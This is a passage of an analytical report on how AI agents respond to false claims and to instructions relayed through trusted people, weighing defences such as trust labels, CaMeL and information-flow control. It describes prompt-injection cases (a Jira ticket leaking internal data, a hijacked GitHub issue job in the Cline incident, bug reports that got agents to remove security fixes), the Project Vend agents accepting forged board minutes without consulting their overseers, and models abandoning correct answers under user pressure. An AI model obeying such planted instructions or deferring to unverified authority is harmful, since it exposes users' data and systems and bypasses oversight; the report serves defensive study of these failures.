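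These tests gave models the reliability figure, but in practice a model usually has to estimate it, and can make mistakes there too. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) highlights a distinction from the Learn2Discern benchmark between misjudging a source and judging it correctly but failing to use that judgement. The benchmark pairs answers with real news outlets whose reliability outside raters have scored. Jhang reports that the models were close to chance at telling reliable outlets from unreliable ones, and that an outlet's popularity influenced them about twice as much as its reliability did. Models might similarly trust a support engineer more because that person files many tickets, though nobody has tested this.

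### Shared origin in the newest models

The most encouraging result comes from *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026), which asked models to estimate the probability of a hidden fact from six reports. Two sources produced three reports each, and each report was right 65% of the time. The researchers varied how strongly errors within a source were correlated, from not at all to completely. The prompt explained all of this, so the models had every number they needed. The researchers compared the models' estimates with the exact probability, which they could calculate for every case.

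Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right throughout. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to agreement. The following table shows the weights in units of one independent report.

| Correlation within a source | Correct weight of three agreeing reports | Weight given by Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.00 | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 |
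| 1 (no new information after the first) | 1.00 | 2.91 |

In the last row, Haiku treated three reports that were together worth one as though they were worth almost three. If the fact started at a 50% probability, three such reports should raise it to 65%, but Haiku's weight corresponds to about 86%. A fourth model, GPT-6 Luna, made the opposite error and stayed too close to the starting probability. Opus and Sol reasoned before answering, while the researchers had turned reasoning off for Haiku and Luna, so the comparison is partly between reasoning settings.

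Shao and colleagues tried to make models count each source only once by telling them to use only the earliest report from each. Opus and Sol followed the instruction, and when the reports were independent, their answers went from nearly perfect to typically wrong by about 21 percentage points. Haiku's answers also got worse when the reports were independent, but improved when they were effectively copies. The same instruction can therefore help one model and harm another, depending on what the model was already doing.

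The best current models can evidently account for reports that share an origin when someone tells them how correlated the reports are. Without that information, skill at reading the reports is not enough. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* proves that no rule based only on the reports' content can treat both copies and genuine corroboration correctly.

### Claims that conflict with the evidence

A model may also have direct evidence that a person's claim is wrong. EchoBench tests models that read medical images by having a confident user assert an incorrect answer about an image. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*, a review of the field, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the commercial models, abandoned a correct answer in 45.98% of trials and GPT-4.1 did so in 59.15%. Some models built for medicine did so more than 95% of the time, partly because they had trouble following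 instructions. Users who presented themselves as senior physicians were the most persuasive.

This resembles the case of the German officer who believed the agents and blamed the radio transmitters. The two commercial models date from early 2025, and later ones may be harder to persuade. But an AI agent gains little from reading the server's logs if a confident engineer can convince it to disregard them.

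A model can notice a conflict and still not act on it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* tests noticing and acting separately on the same problems. Suppose a model has to work out 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and a calculator reports 137. The researchers asked the model in one trial whether a proposed answer like this was valid, and in another had it solve the problem with that answer supplied. They tested 12 models from four families on problems in arithmetic, logic and several sciences.

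On the logic problems, after models correctly rejected an answer they were asked to check, they still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when solving the problem. On some science problems, they did so up to 99.4% of the time. The researchers found a signal in a Llama model that marked the answer as invalid, but changing that signal barely affected the decision. Changing the corresponding signal in a Gemma model did affect the decision.

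A company might respond to false tickets by first asking the model whether each one looks plausible. These results suggest that the model could answer sensibly without the answer affecting what the agent does next, unless other software makes the agent wait when the answer is no. However, the models in the study could check their answers by calculation, which is rarely possible with a doubtful ticket.

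### Customers who misstate the facts

Customers have everyday reasons to lie to an AI agent, and tests of customer service agents come closer to measuring what an agent does. In τ-bench, which the software company Sierra released in 2024, an agent handles requests for a fictional shop and airline while another language model plays the customer. The agent has a written policy and tools for searching and changing a database. The score depends mainly on whether the database ends up in the right state, so an agent gets no credit for expressing doubt if it then issues a refund it should have refused.

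Most of the simulated customers are honest, but in some of the airline tasks the customer makes a false claim. A customer may claim a membership level they don't have, or say that an earlier representative approved a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agent can look up the membership level, but it has no record of the supposed approval. It should refuse the cancellation even if it finds the customer convincing, because the policy doesn't allow cancellations on a customer's word. The cancellation tool doesn't enforce the rules, so the model must apply them itself.

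GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, completed fewer than half of the tasks in the original test, and later models have done much better. These scores are weak evidence of how models handle lying customers, because the test also includes complicated but honest requests, and an agent can fail a task for other reasons, such as choosing the wrong flight.

In 2025 IBM researchers built a harder version with an automated attacker called CRAFT. One part of it identified the rules in its way, another planned a false story to get around them, and a third advised on which facts to leave out. CRAFT obtained forbidden refunds and changes more often than emotional pleading, threats or standard tricks for making models ignore their safeguards. A lie that fits the policy seems to work better than pressure. But CRAFT lies to the agent directly, so it doesn't show how agents respond when a trusted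 person passes on the lie.

### The forged documents in Project Vend

The best-known case of an AI agent accepting people's false claims comes from Project Vend, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a Claude model called Claudius run a small vending-machine shop. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by chat. Anthropic staff talked an early version into giving them discounts. In late 2025 the companies put the shop in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where reporters tried to get items for free.

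One reporter told Claudius it was breaking a made-up company rule and demanded that it stop charging. Claudius set all its prices to zero. Anthropic and Andon Labs then introduced a new version with a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to keep the shop profitable.

Another reporter, Katherine Long, responded with forged documents. One purported to show that the shop was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's employees. Others were minutes of a board meeting that had never happened, at which the board had supposedly suspended Seymour Cash's authority and stopped all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to Seymour Cash, the chief executive, which accepted the board's decision after the two agents discussed it. Everything was free again, and the shop ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

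The documents contained false statements about who had authority and what those people had decided, not hidden commands. Accepting those statements removed the restriction that the second agent existed to enforce. A message to the people who had set up the shop would have settled the matter, but the two agents talked to each other instead. Neither had any evidence beyond the documents, so their conversation added no information.

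Long lied to Claudius directly, so no deceived person passed on the false story at that step. The next step was more like the engineer's ticket, because Seymour Cash received the story from a colleague that had already accepted it. The comparison is limited, because that colleague was an AI and Seymour Cash was dealing with the same documents.

Anthropic suggested that the long chat history had made it harder for Claudius to keep track of its goals, and said that the model had fewer safeguards than the public version. The setting was also playful and the stakes were low, since the agent mostly handled snacks. An agent that can shut down servers would presumably work under stricter rules, but stricter rules alone would not have stopped the forged minutes from working, because the minutes falsely recorded that the people entitled to change the rules had just done so.

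## When a relayed message also carries instructions

In the server case, the engineer may never read the passage addressed to the AI agent in the caller's "diagnostic report". The same report would probably fail if the caller sent it straight to the agent, because developers train models to be wary of instructions from strangers.

The software around a language model marks each piece of input with a role, such as developer, user or tool (which covers files, emails and web pages the model fetches). Models learn to obey the developer and the user, and to treat tool output as information. But the software assigns the role based on how the text arrived, and it usually has no record of who wrote it. An outsider's instructions can therefore gain authority when a colleague, such as the engineer, passes them on.

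| What the engineer does | How the outsider's text reaches the model | What the text gains |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the outsider's message and asks an AI tool to process it | As tool output | The engineer's permissions, because the tool can read and change whatever the engineer can |
| Forwards the message to the agent | Below the engineer's name, perhaps with the original sender still visible | A trusted sender |
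| Pastes the text into a ticket or chat | Inside the engineer's own message | The authority of the engineer's own requests |

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides a baseline for instructions that nobody relays. It reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models by planting text in emails, files and web pages. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5%, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The caller in the server case cannot send the engineer 200 diagnostic reports, so they need a higher chance each time. Getting the text into the engineer's own message may provide it.

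### An instruction inside the answer to a question

In *ASPI*, Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026) measured how much the route matters. They built 728 scenarios from AgentDojo, an existing test in which agents use simulated office, chat, travel and banking tools. Each scenario pairs an ordinary task with an attacker's goal. In one, the user asks when their next yoga class is, and the attacker wants the agent to email everyone the user is meeting that day.

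The researchers then made an incomplete version of each task by deleting one detail that the agent could not look up, such as the word "yoga". The agent should ask the user for this detail. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played the user and supplied it. In the attack conditions, the attacker's instruction appeared either in the user's answer or in tool output that the agent read afterwards.

The following table shows the *attack success rate*, the share of test cases in which the adversary achieves its goal. The columns headed "after a question" cover only the tasks in which the model asked a question, which make up between 54% and 81% of the total.

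| Model | Tool output, complete task | Tool output, after a question | Answer returned by the question tool | User's message, complete task | User's message, after a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.1% | 2.6% | 2.2% | 75.7% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 4.9% | 54.0% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.0% | 66.3% | 59.2% |
| o3 | 1.8% | 1.5% | 34.0% | 33.5% | 47.8% |
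| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 3.7% | 24.3% | 74.7% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.2% | 7.4% | 35.7% | 84.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.9% | 36.8% | 63.2% | 47.0% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.7% | 14.5% | 42.2% | 29.8% | 55.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65.4% | 50.9% | 77.3% | 65.5% | 78.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.1% | 12.2% | 63.1% | 68.3% | 90.6% |

In Sehwag and colleagues' main comparison (the first and third columns), Gemini 3 Flash followed 35.7% of the instructions that came back as an answer and 2.2% of those in ordinary tool output. For o3 the figures were 34.0% and 1.8%, while Claude Opus 4.7 stayed near 2% in both cases. The agents usually asked sensible questions, so bad questions do not explain the increase. When an attack worked, the agent often completed the user's task as well, which would make the attack harder for the user to notice.

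Two things change between those columns. The agent is in a different *state*, because it has just asked a question, and the instruction arrives through a different *channel*, because it comes back as the answer. The second column separates the two effects, since there the agent has asked a question but the instruction still arrives in ordinary tool output:

total change = (column 2 − column 1) + (column 3 − column 2)

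The first bracket is the effect of the state and the second is the effect of the channel. On only the tasks where the model asked a question, o3's total change was +31.3 percentage points, made up of −1.2 for the state and +32.5 for the channel. For Gemini 3 Flash, the state added 5.0 points and the channel added 28.3. For DeepSeek V3.2, having asked a question made the agent more resistant to attacks in tool output (−16.1), but the channel added 26.3 points. So asking a question mostly makes agents more willing to follow the answer, and does not generally make them gullible about everything they read next.

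Part of the channel effect may come from wording. The attacker's goal stayed the same, but the simulated user included the instruction in a reply to the agent's specific question, which probably made it fit better than text planted in a file.

The last two columns matter more for pasted text, and Claude Opus 4.7 no longer looks safe in them. It followed 2.2% of the instructions that came back through its question tool but 58.3% of those in the user's message after a question, even though both were supposed to be the same person's reply. It followed 75.7% when the instruction was part of the user's original request. The model seems to have treated the question tool's output as cautiously as a web page, and the user's message as what the user wanted.

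The high figures in those columns may not be failures. The researchers had the attack text written to sound like a casual message from the user. If a user appears to ask for two things, an assistant is supposed to do both, and the model has little evidence that somebody else wrote the second request. A supplier's report pasted in by an engineer would contain more clues, such as a change of style or a heading, but ASPI does not test whether models use them.

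Sehwag and colleagues also tried two defences on the two Gemini models. A prompt guard scanned incoming messages and removed suspicious segments but left the rest of the answer in place. A tool filter removed tools that the task did not seem to need. All the figures below are for tasks in which the agent had asked a question.

| Model and defence | Attack in the answer | Attack in the user's message | Tasks completed when nobody attacked |
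|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, none | 35.7% | 85.5% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompt guard | 27.0% | 37.3% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, tool filter | 23.9% | 63.2% | 49.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, none | 24.3% | 82.8% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompt guard | 12.3% | 34.3% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, tool filter | 19.3% | 56.0% | 68.8% |

The prompt guard more than halved the number of successful attacks through the user's message, but with it Gemini 3 Flash completed less than half as many tasks for honest users. The tool filter stopped fewer attacks but disrupted fewer honest tasks. It cannot remove a tool that the honest task also needs, so an attacker who wants the agent to send an email is most likely to succeed when the user wants to send one too.

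Sehwag and colleagues describe how a sincere intermediary could pass on an attacker's instruction. The agent asks the user for a date, the user looks it up in a shared document that the attacker has altered, and the user's answer includes the instruction. They present this as a realistic scenario, but no real person relayed anything in these tests.

The simulated user passed on the instruction every time, but a real user often wouldn't. Someone who opens a tampered document to find a date will probably type only the date. They will relay the instruction only if they copy a whole passage or are persuaded that the extra step is part of the task. The overall risk is the chance that the person relays the instruction multiplied by the chance that the model then follows it, and ASPI measures only the second. If one user in ten relayed the instruction, Gemini 3 Flash's 35.7% rate of following it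 would mean an overall risk of less than 4%.

Sehwag and colleagues think their figures are more likely to be too low than too high, because each task lacked only one detail and needed only one answer. Longer exchanges, with several missing details, would give an attacker more places to put an instruction. This argument is plausible and also applies to an engineer answering questions about a break-in, who would more likely paste a page of logs than a single word.

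### An outsider's ticket and an engineer's permissions

In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks demonstrated an attack through a support ticket. *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025) describes a company that handles customer requests in Jira Service Management, Atlassian's help-desk product. Atlassian had released a connector that lets AI models read and change records there. An outsider submitted a ticket containing an instruction. When a support engineer used an AI tool to process the ticket, the model collected internal data and wrote it into the ticket, where the outsider could read it.

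The outsider had no access to the connector and needed the engineer to use the tool. The engineer supplied the permissions, since the model could read whatever the engineer could, but did not repeat the outsider's words or vouch for them. Checking whether the engineer believed the ticket would therefore have been irrelevant.

This was a demonstration, and Cato sells a product for controlling such tools, so it is weak evidence of how often the attack would work. But Atlassian itself acknowledges the general risk, warning customers that models are "highly susceptible to unexpected instructions" and that letting agents act on people's behalf carries inherent risks.

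Waizel and colleagues also sketch a version involving more people. An attacker takes over a business partner's email account and submits a feature request. A product manager replies with the help of an AI tool, which follows an instruction in the request and inserts a link into other employees' tasks. One of those employees clicks the link because it seems to come from inside the company, and this gives the attacker a way into the network. Cato did not report testing the whole chain.

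### Bug reports that ask for insecure code

Repair agents read a description of a software bug and write a patch, a change to the code that fixes it. They differ from the help-desk tools because a bug report is supposed to tell the agent what to do. A rule against following instructions from outsiders would stop a repair agent from working on any public project.

For *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (2025), Przymus, Happe and Cito wrote 51 malicious reports for open-source projects and gave them to SWE-agent, a well-known repair agent. In 46 cases the agent did what the report was designed to achieve. Thirteen of those reports only wasted effort, and the other 33 were meant to weaken security. In one of the 33, the researchers asked for the removal of a recent security fix, claiming that it was breaking legitimate uses of the software. The agent removed it, and neither GitHub's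 AI reviewer nor a standard scanning tool flagged the change.

That report combined a false fact with a request that would be reasonable if the fact were true, because developers do withdraw fixes that cause problems. A filter looking for suspicious commands would find little in it. The best filter that Przymus and colleagues tried blocked 47% of the reports, and checks on the finished patches caught 58%.

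Later research used reports that kept a genuine bug and added a harmful requirement, presented as routine maintenance. The resulting patch fixes the bug and passes the project's tests, which don't check for the new weakness. *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) found that up to 91% of the working patches were insecure, depending on the agent and model. *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) built 750 such reports from 150 real repair tasks. Across three models (GPT-5 Mini, MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-R), the agent produced a working but insecure patch 51.7% of the time.

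Trad and colleagues had first tested each report on an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro, and kept only those that led it to insert the harmful code. The 51.7% is therefore the rate for attacks that had already worked on another model. The figure is still relevant because an attacker could test reports the same way, but an untested report would succeed less often. Detection was poor. Models that judged the reports were right 62.3% of the time on average, and adding checks on the patches raised this only to 65.9%.

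In all three studies the report went straight to the agent, but real projects may put a person in between. Przymus and colleagues mention two possible safeguards: having developers choose which reports the agent handles, or accepting reports only from trusted contributors. Either would stop many strangers but would also create an intermediary. A developer who assigns a convincing report to the agent has in effect approved it, and a stranger who cannot file a report can describe the "bug" to a contributor who can.

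### The Cline incident

Cline is a coding assistant that developers install on their own computers. On 21 December 2025 its makers added an automated job in which a Claude model read and responded to every new issue posted to the project on GitHub. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), anyone with a GitHub account could post an issue, and the model could run commands. The security researcher Adnan Khan realised that an instruction in an issue's title could take control of the job. The job had few permissions, but it shared stored files with another job that could publish new versions of Cline.

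Khan reported this privately on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing about it until Khan published the finding on 9 February, and then removed the job within 30 minutes. The company tried to cancel the credentials an attacker might have obtained, but deleted the wrong one. On 17 February someone used the remaining credential to publish an altered version of Cline, which installed another program, OpenClaw, on users' machines. Developers downloaded the altered version about 4,000 times in eight hours, according to the security company StepSecurity, cited in The Hacker News (2026). OpenClaw is a legitimate AI agent, so the damage was small.

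The job ran automatically whenever someone posted an issue, so no maintainer had to open or forward the attacker's text before it reached the model. The intruder also may not have got the credential by Khan's method. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that the intruder "reportedly" did. The incident is good evidence that an outsider's text can reach powerful tools through an AI that sorts messages, but it is not evidence about deceived colleagues. A maintainer who had to start the job by hand might have noticed a strange title, or might have started it anyway, as the engineer did in the Jira demonstration.

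### Manuscripts that reviewers gave to chatbots

Academic reviewing has produced clearer evidence of real people carrying instructions to a model. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports that in July 2025, 18 manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv contained hidden text addressed to AI reviewers. Some of it was a plain demand for a positive review, and some was a detailed scheme for evaluating the paper. The article rejects the defence that this practice catches reviewers who improperly use AI, because the hidden instructions consistently served the manuscript authors' own interests.

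If a reviewer uploads such a manuscript to a chatbot, the author is the adversary and the reviewer is an intermediary who doesn't know the instruction is there. The reviewer may then pass on the result by submitting the chatbot's assessment to editors who trust it as an expert's opinion. The 18 manuscripts show that people tried this, but not that any manuscript received a better review.

The organisers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hid text in the papers they sent out to catch reviewers who broke the conference's rules on AI use. A person would not see the text, but a chatbot would read it and leave a recognisable trace in any review it wrote. The organisers caught several hundred reviewers. The conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because reviewers connected with them had broken the rules, according to *On Violations of LLM Review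 Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026).

This is probably the largest demonstration so far that a planted instruction can pass through a real person. Hundreds of people gave a model a document containing instructions they hadn't seen, then submitted its output without noticing that it had followed them. The success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many other reviewers used a chatbot that ignored the text. The instruction was also harmless, and a model might be more cautious about one that asked it to send private data or shut down a server. These reviewers were breaking the rules, so they may have been less careful than an engineer filing a ticket.

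### Labels that record where text came from

Filters are meant to recognise malicious text, but a system can also restrict what text may do based on its source. It attaches a *trust label* to the text, which records how far the source may direct the system's actions.

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a version for language models in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They trained a model to rank the developer's instructions first, then the user's, and those in tool output last. The model should ignore any instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranked one. The near-zero figures for tool output in ASPI suggest that training of this general kind can work well. It makes a model less likely to obey instructions in tool output, but doesn't guarantee that it won't. It also gives the user's message authority, so a model that has learned the hierarchy perfectly may follow whatever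 the engineer pastes, unless it conflicts with the developer's rules.

Computer scientists worked out stricter rules long before language models existed. Kenneth Biba, in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), described ways to stop unreliable information from contaminating reliable information. One of them can be written with numbers. Give outsiders' text the label 0, employees' text 1 and the developer's rules 2. Anything the system derives from several inputs gets the lowest of their labels:

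label(result) = min(label(input 1), label(input 2), ...)

Each action then has a minimum label. If shutting down a server requires a label of 1, the agent cannot do it based on anything that includes a 0.

This gives a guarantee that no filter can. If the software applies the labels correctly and the text from employees and the developer stays the same, the agent will shut down exactly the same servers no matter what outsiders write, however clever it is and whether it contains a command or a false fact. The drawback in the server case is that an agent outsiders can't influence at all also can't respond when a real supplier reports a real break-in.

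Two recent designs apply this idea to AI agents while keeping more of their usefulness. Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich researchers described CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose the engineer asks the agent to find the name of the affected server in the supplier's report and send it to the duty manager. CaMeL handles this in steps:

1. One model reads only the engineer's request and writes a short program: open the report, extract the name, send it to the manager.
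2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the report and returns the name.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from.
4. Before each action, the software checks whether the rules allow values from that source to be used in that way.

CaMeL completes its program before any model reads the report, so an instruction in the report to shut down other machines has no effect. The report can still supply the wrong server name, and CaMeL's rules can limit where that name goes but can't correct it. In the revised version of the paper, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without this protection.

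Microsoft researchers described FIDES in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). FIDES labels all the data an agent handles and can store an untrusted document under a placeholder, so the planning model can move the document around without reading it. If the model needs to read it, everything the model decides afterwards gets a lower trust label, and the software blocks actions that require a higher one. As with CaMeL, ordinary software enforces the rule, so an attacker cannot bypass it by persuading the model.

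### When a person raises the label

Both designs assume that the user's request is trustworthy. If the engineer types "follow the steps below" and pastes the supplier's report, CaMeL's first model reads the report as part of the request and may write the attacker's steps into the program. The guarantee still formally holds because no text with a low label influenced the program; the outsider's text already had a high label as part of the request.

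*Endorsement* is the step that gives content from an untrusted source a higher trust label. Practical systems need it. Clark and Wilson's *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987) notes that businesses constantly have to turn unverified input, such as a customer's form, into records they rely on. It proposes that only approved procedures should do this, and that each must either convert the input properly or reject it. Pasting endorses content without such a procedure. The engineer checks nothing and probably doesn't know that the label has changed.

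Clicking "approve" is a more deliberate endorsement, but how much information it adds depends on what the person sees and already believes. A relayed instruction often asks for something the intermediary doesn't know about, so a prompt that names the exact action can expose it. If the agent asks whether to shut down four servers and the engineer expected one, the engineer may well stop it. But if the caller has already convinced the engineer that all four servers are under attack, the engineer will approve, and the approval adds no information. The agent's own summary is a poor basis for the decision because it may not reveal the attack. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, successful attacks usually also had to leave no sign of themselves in the agent's final response.

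One response is to check the user's message as well. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places a second model between the agent and its tools. This model does not receive outside documents directly. It checks whether each proposed action suits the assistant's role, serves the user's request, and uses the right details, such as the right recipient. The role check applies even to actions the user requests. The paper reports that attacks succeeded 0.65% of the time overall, and 0% of the time when the instruction was inside the user's message.

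The second figure comes from simple language tasks in which the planted instruction was for a different task from the assistant's own. A shutdown command pasted into a ticket would be harder to catch, because shutting down infected machines is the agent's job. The attacks were also fixed and written by hand, and Dziemian and colleagues note that attackers who adapt to a defence have broken other defences with reported attack success rates of 0%.

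A better reply to the pasting problem is that labels could follow the text. When an engineer copies a paragraph from an external email, the help-desk program could record where it came from and keep its label at 0 in a ticket otherwise labeled 1. Forwarded messages could keep their original sender in a form the agent's software can check. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for its models, already takes a step in this direction by giving quoted text and attachments no authority of their own by default. These measures would deal with much of the accidental relaying, including the attached diagnostic report in the server case.

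It fails when the engineer retypes the text, summarises it or hears it over the phone, because the software then receives only what the engineer typed. Applying Biba's rule to people would fix this, but it would lower the engineer's label after every conversation with an outsider, and support engineers talk to outsiders all day.

The labels would also block legitimate work. Engineers paste a supplier's repair steps into tickets because they want someone to carry them out. If the agent has to ask someone to endorse the steps each time, people who approve dozens of requests a day will stop reading them. Labelling each paragraph separately helps only if the model that makes the decisions doesn't read the untrusted ones. If it does, its decision takes the lowest trust label in the ticket. A company could accept that restriction for shutting down servers, which is rare and disruptive, and do without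 it when the agent is only choosing which team gets the ticket.

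## Checking a report before believing it

Before an AI agent shuts down a server because a ticket reports a break-in, the company can check who filed the ticket, whether that person is lying, how reliable they have been, and how they know about the break-in. A check is useful only if true reports pass it more often than false ones. Several common checks aren't useful when the person is sincere but deceived, because that person passes them whether or not the report is true.

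### Identity checks and digital signatures

An identity check shows who sent a report. The engineer logs in with a password and perhaps a code from a phone. This takes a few seconds and stops most strangers from filing tickets as staff.

A digital signature adds evidence that nobody has altered the report. The sender's software combines the message with a secret key to produce the signature, which is a string of characters. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text. If someone later changes "one server" to "four servers", the check fails. But the check uses only the text, the signature and the public key, so it also succeeds when the engineer signs a false ticket.

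American phone companies use signatures to combat faked caller numbers. A carrier gives a call the highest rating if it knows the customer and knows that the customer is allowed to use the number. A fraudster who rents a number legitimately can get that rating too, and an engineer might wrongly take it as a sign that the caller is honest.

These checks are still worth having, since without them the adversary wouldn't need to deceive an employee at all.

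### Lie detection

A lie detector, whether a person or a machine, checks whether someone believes what they are saying. The engineer believes the false ticket, so even a perfect lie detector would not flag it.

People without training or equipment are only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truths in real time. Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis, *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges working under these conditions. The judges were right 54% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. They correctly classified 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

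The judges therefore judged 47% of the lies and 39% of the truthful statements to be lies, so a verdict of "lying" is only about 1.2 times as likely for a lie as for a truthful statement. If one ticket in a hundred contained a deliberate lie, judges this accurate would accuse 39% of the honest engineers, and only about one accusation in 80 would be correct. The check's main harm would be to people whose reports the company needs.

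Researchers have long disagreed about whether people miss lies because they look for the wrong signs or because liars give few useful ones. Hartwig and Bond's *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tested both explanations and mostly supported the second. It also found that people strongly associate seeming incompetent with lying. An engineer who sounds unsure while describing a confusing phone call might therefore look less honest than the caller did.

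AI judges have not done much better. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) report 12 studies in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged whether people were telling the truth. They varied the type and length of the statements, the share that were lies, and the model's persona. The model's best accuracy was 57.7%, for statements about how people felt about their friends. MSUToday (2025), Michigan State University's news site, reports that the experiments involved more than 19,000 "AI participants", but these were all one model in different personas, so the large number is little evidence of how other models would perform. Gemini 1.5 Flash was also a small model from 2024, and a current one might do better.

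Even a better model wouldn't solve the engineer's problem, because the only liar in the server case is the caller, whom the agent never hears. A company that records its calls could have a model assess the caller's voice and words, but based on the 2025 evidence, that assessment would deserve very little weight.

### Grading the source and the information

NATO forces grade each intelligence report on two scales, one for the reliability of the source and one for the likely truth of the information. British naval intelligence developed the system, often called the Admiralty Code, during the Second World War. The source gets a letter from A ("completely reliable") to E ("unreliable"), or F if nobody can judge its reliability. The information gets a number from 1 ("confirmed by other sources") to 5 ("improbable"), or 6 if nobody can judge its truth. A report graded B2 comes from a usually reliable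 source and is probably true.

Grading the source and the claim separately makes it possible to record that a good source has sent an unlikely claim (A5), or that a bad source has sent a well-confirmed one (E1). In practice, people tend to match the two grades. Readers also learn very little from a grade if almost every report gets the same one. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes an earlier US Army field exercise in which fewer than half of the reports were graded. Of those that were, 87% had matching grades, such as A1 or C3, and 74% were B2.

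Samet tested how 37 US Army captains used the scales. Only 10 treated the two grades as independent, as the army manual required. The others expected a report from a good source to have a good accuracy grade too. When the captains estimated the chance that a report was true, they relied more on the accuracy grade than on the source grade. On average they gave an E1 report (unreliable source, confirmed information) about a 75% chance and an A5 report (reliable source, improbable information) less than 40%.

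The captains were each fairly consistent over the two weeks but disagreed widely with each other. A warning from a "fairly reliable" source meant a 40% chance of an attack to one captain and 80% to another. An AI system that receives only the grade would have to guess what the person who assigned it meant. Samet suggested replacing the two grades with a single probability that the report is true. That would reduce the ambiguity but hide whether the doubt concerned the source or the claim.

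The wording of the question also matters. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) showed combinations of grades to 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public. The analysts rated E1 information as more likely to be accurate than A5 information, but A5 as more trustworthy. Both questions were about the information, so the word "trustworthy" seems to have made the analysts think about the source. A company that asks a reviewer whether a ticket is trustworthy may therefore get an answer about the engineer, so it would do better to ask how likely the server is to be infected.

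Kelly and colleagues also re-examined an earlier finding that people judge conflicting grades, such as A5, less consistently than matching ones. The effect disappeared when they scored consistency differently. Participants saw grades without reports, so the study can't show how much weight analysts would give a grade attached to a persuasive report.

The top grade for information, "confirmed by other sources", can mislead when those sources share an origin. Two engineers who spoke to the same caller appear to confirm each other, but their agreement is only limited evidence. Samet raised the same problem, asking what the grade should mean when a few sources all report the same highly improbable thing.

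Grading each report takes little effort, but someone has to learn the scales and keep records of how often sources were right. The deceived engineer's report would pass easily, because the engineer has a good record and the claim is plausible.

### Whose reliability counts

The NATO grades are ambiguous when a report passes through several people. The engineer might deserve an A or B, while the caller, whom nobody at the company has dealt with before, should get an F. If the help desk grades only the engineer, the caller's story gets the engineer's grade.

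British police forms deal with this more directly. College of Policing's *Completing an intelligence report*, the current guidance from the professional body for police in England and Wales, has staff grade the source as reliable, untested or not reliable. They then grade how the source knows the information:

- A: the source witnessed it
- B: the source learned of it indirectly, but separate first-hand information corroborates it
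- C: someone else told the source
- D: there is no way to assess it
- E: there is reason to think it is false

An officer who sees something on patrol grades it A, while a remark that a member of the public overheard could be a C. To grade a report B, staff should make sure that the corroboration comes from a different original source. Three tickets about one phone call would not meet this condition.

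The police grades can still go wrong in the server case, because it isn't obvious whether the engineer is the source or the person filing the report.

| Who the form treats as the source | Grade for the source | Grade for how they know |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer | Reliable | C, because the caller told them |
| The caller | Untested | A, if the company accepts the caller's claim to have seen the evidence |

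Each row contains a warning, but a careless reader could combine "reliable" from the first with "A" from the second. The two grades need to describe the same person. The A in the second row also means little, because the caller can lie about having seen the evidence.

An earlier version of the guidance, the College of Policing's *Intelligence report* (2015), directs intelligence units to treat the person who recorded a report as credible unless there is an obvious discrepancy. This is a sensible way to judge whether an officer recorded a conversation honestly, but it doesn't help establish whether the other person in the conversation was telling the truth.

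To protect informants, police must write reports that don't reveal how close the source was to the information. Readers therefore depend on the letter grade and can't use the wording to correct a wrong one. Companies usually don't have this problem because they can leave the caller's name and number in the ticket.

### A field for "how do you know this?"

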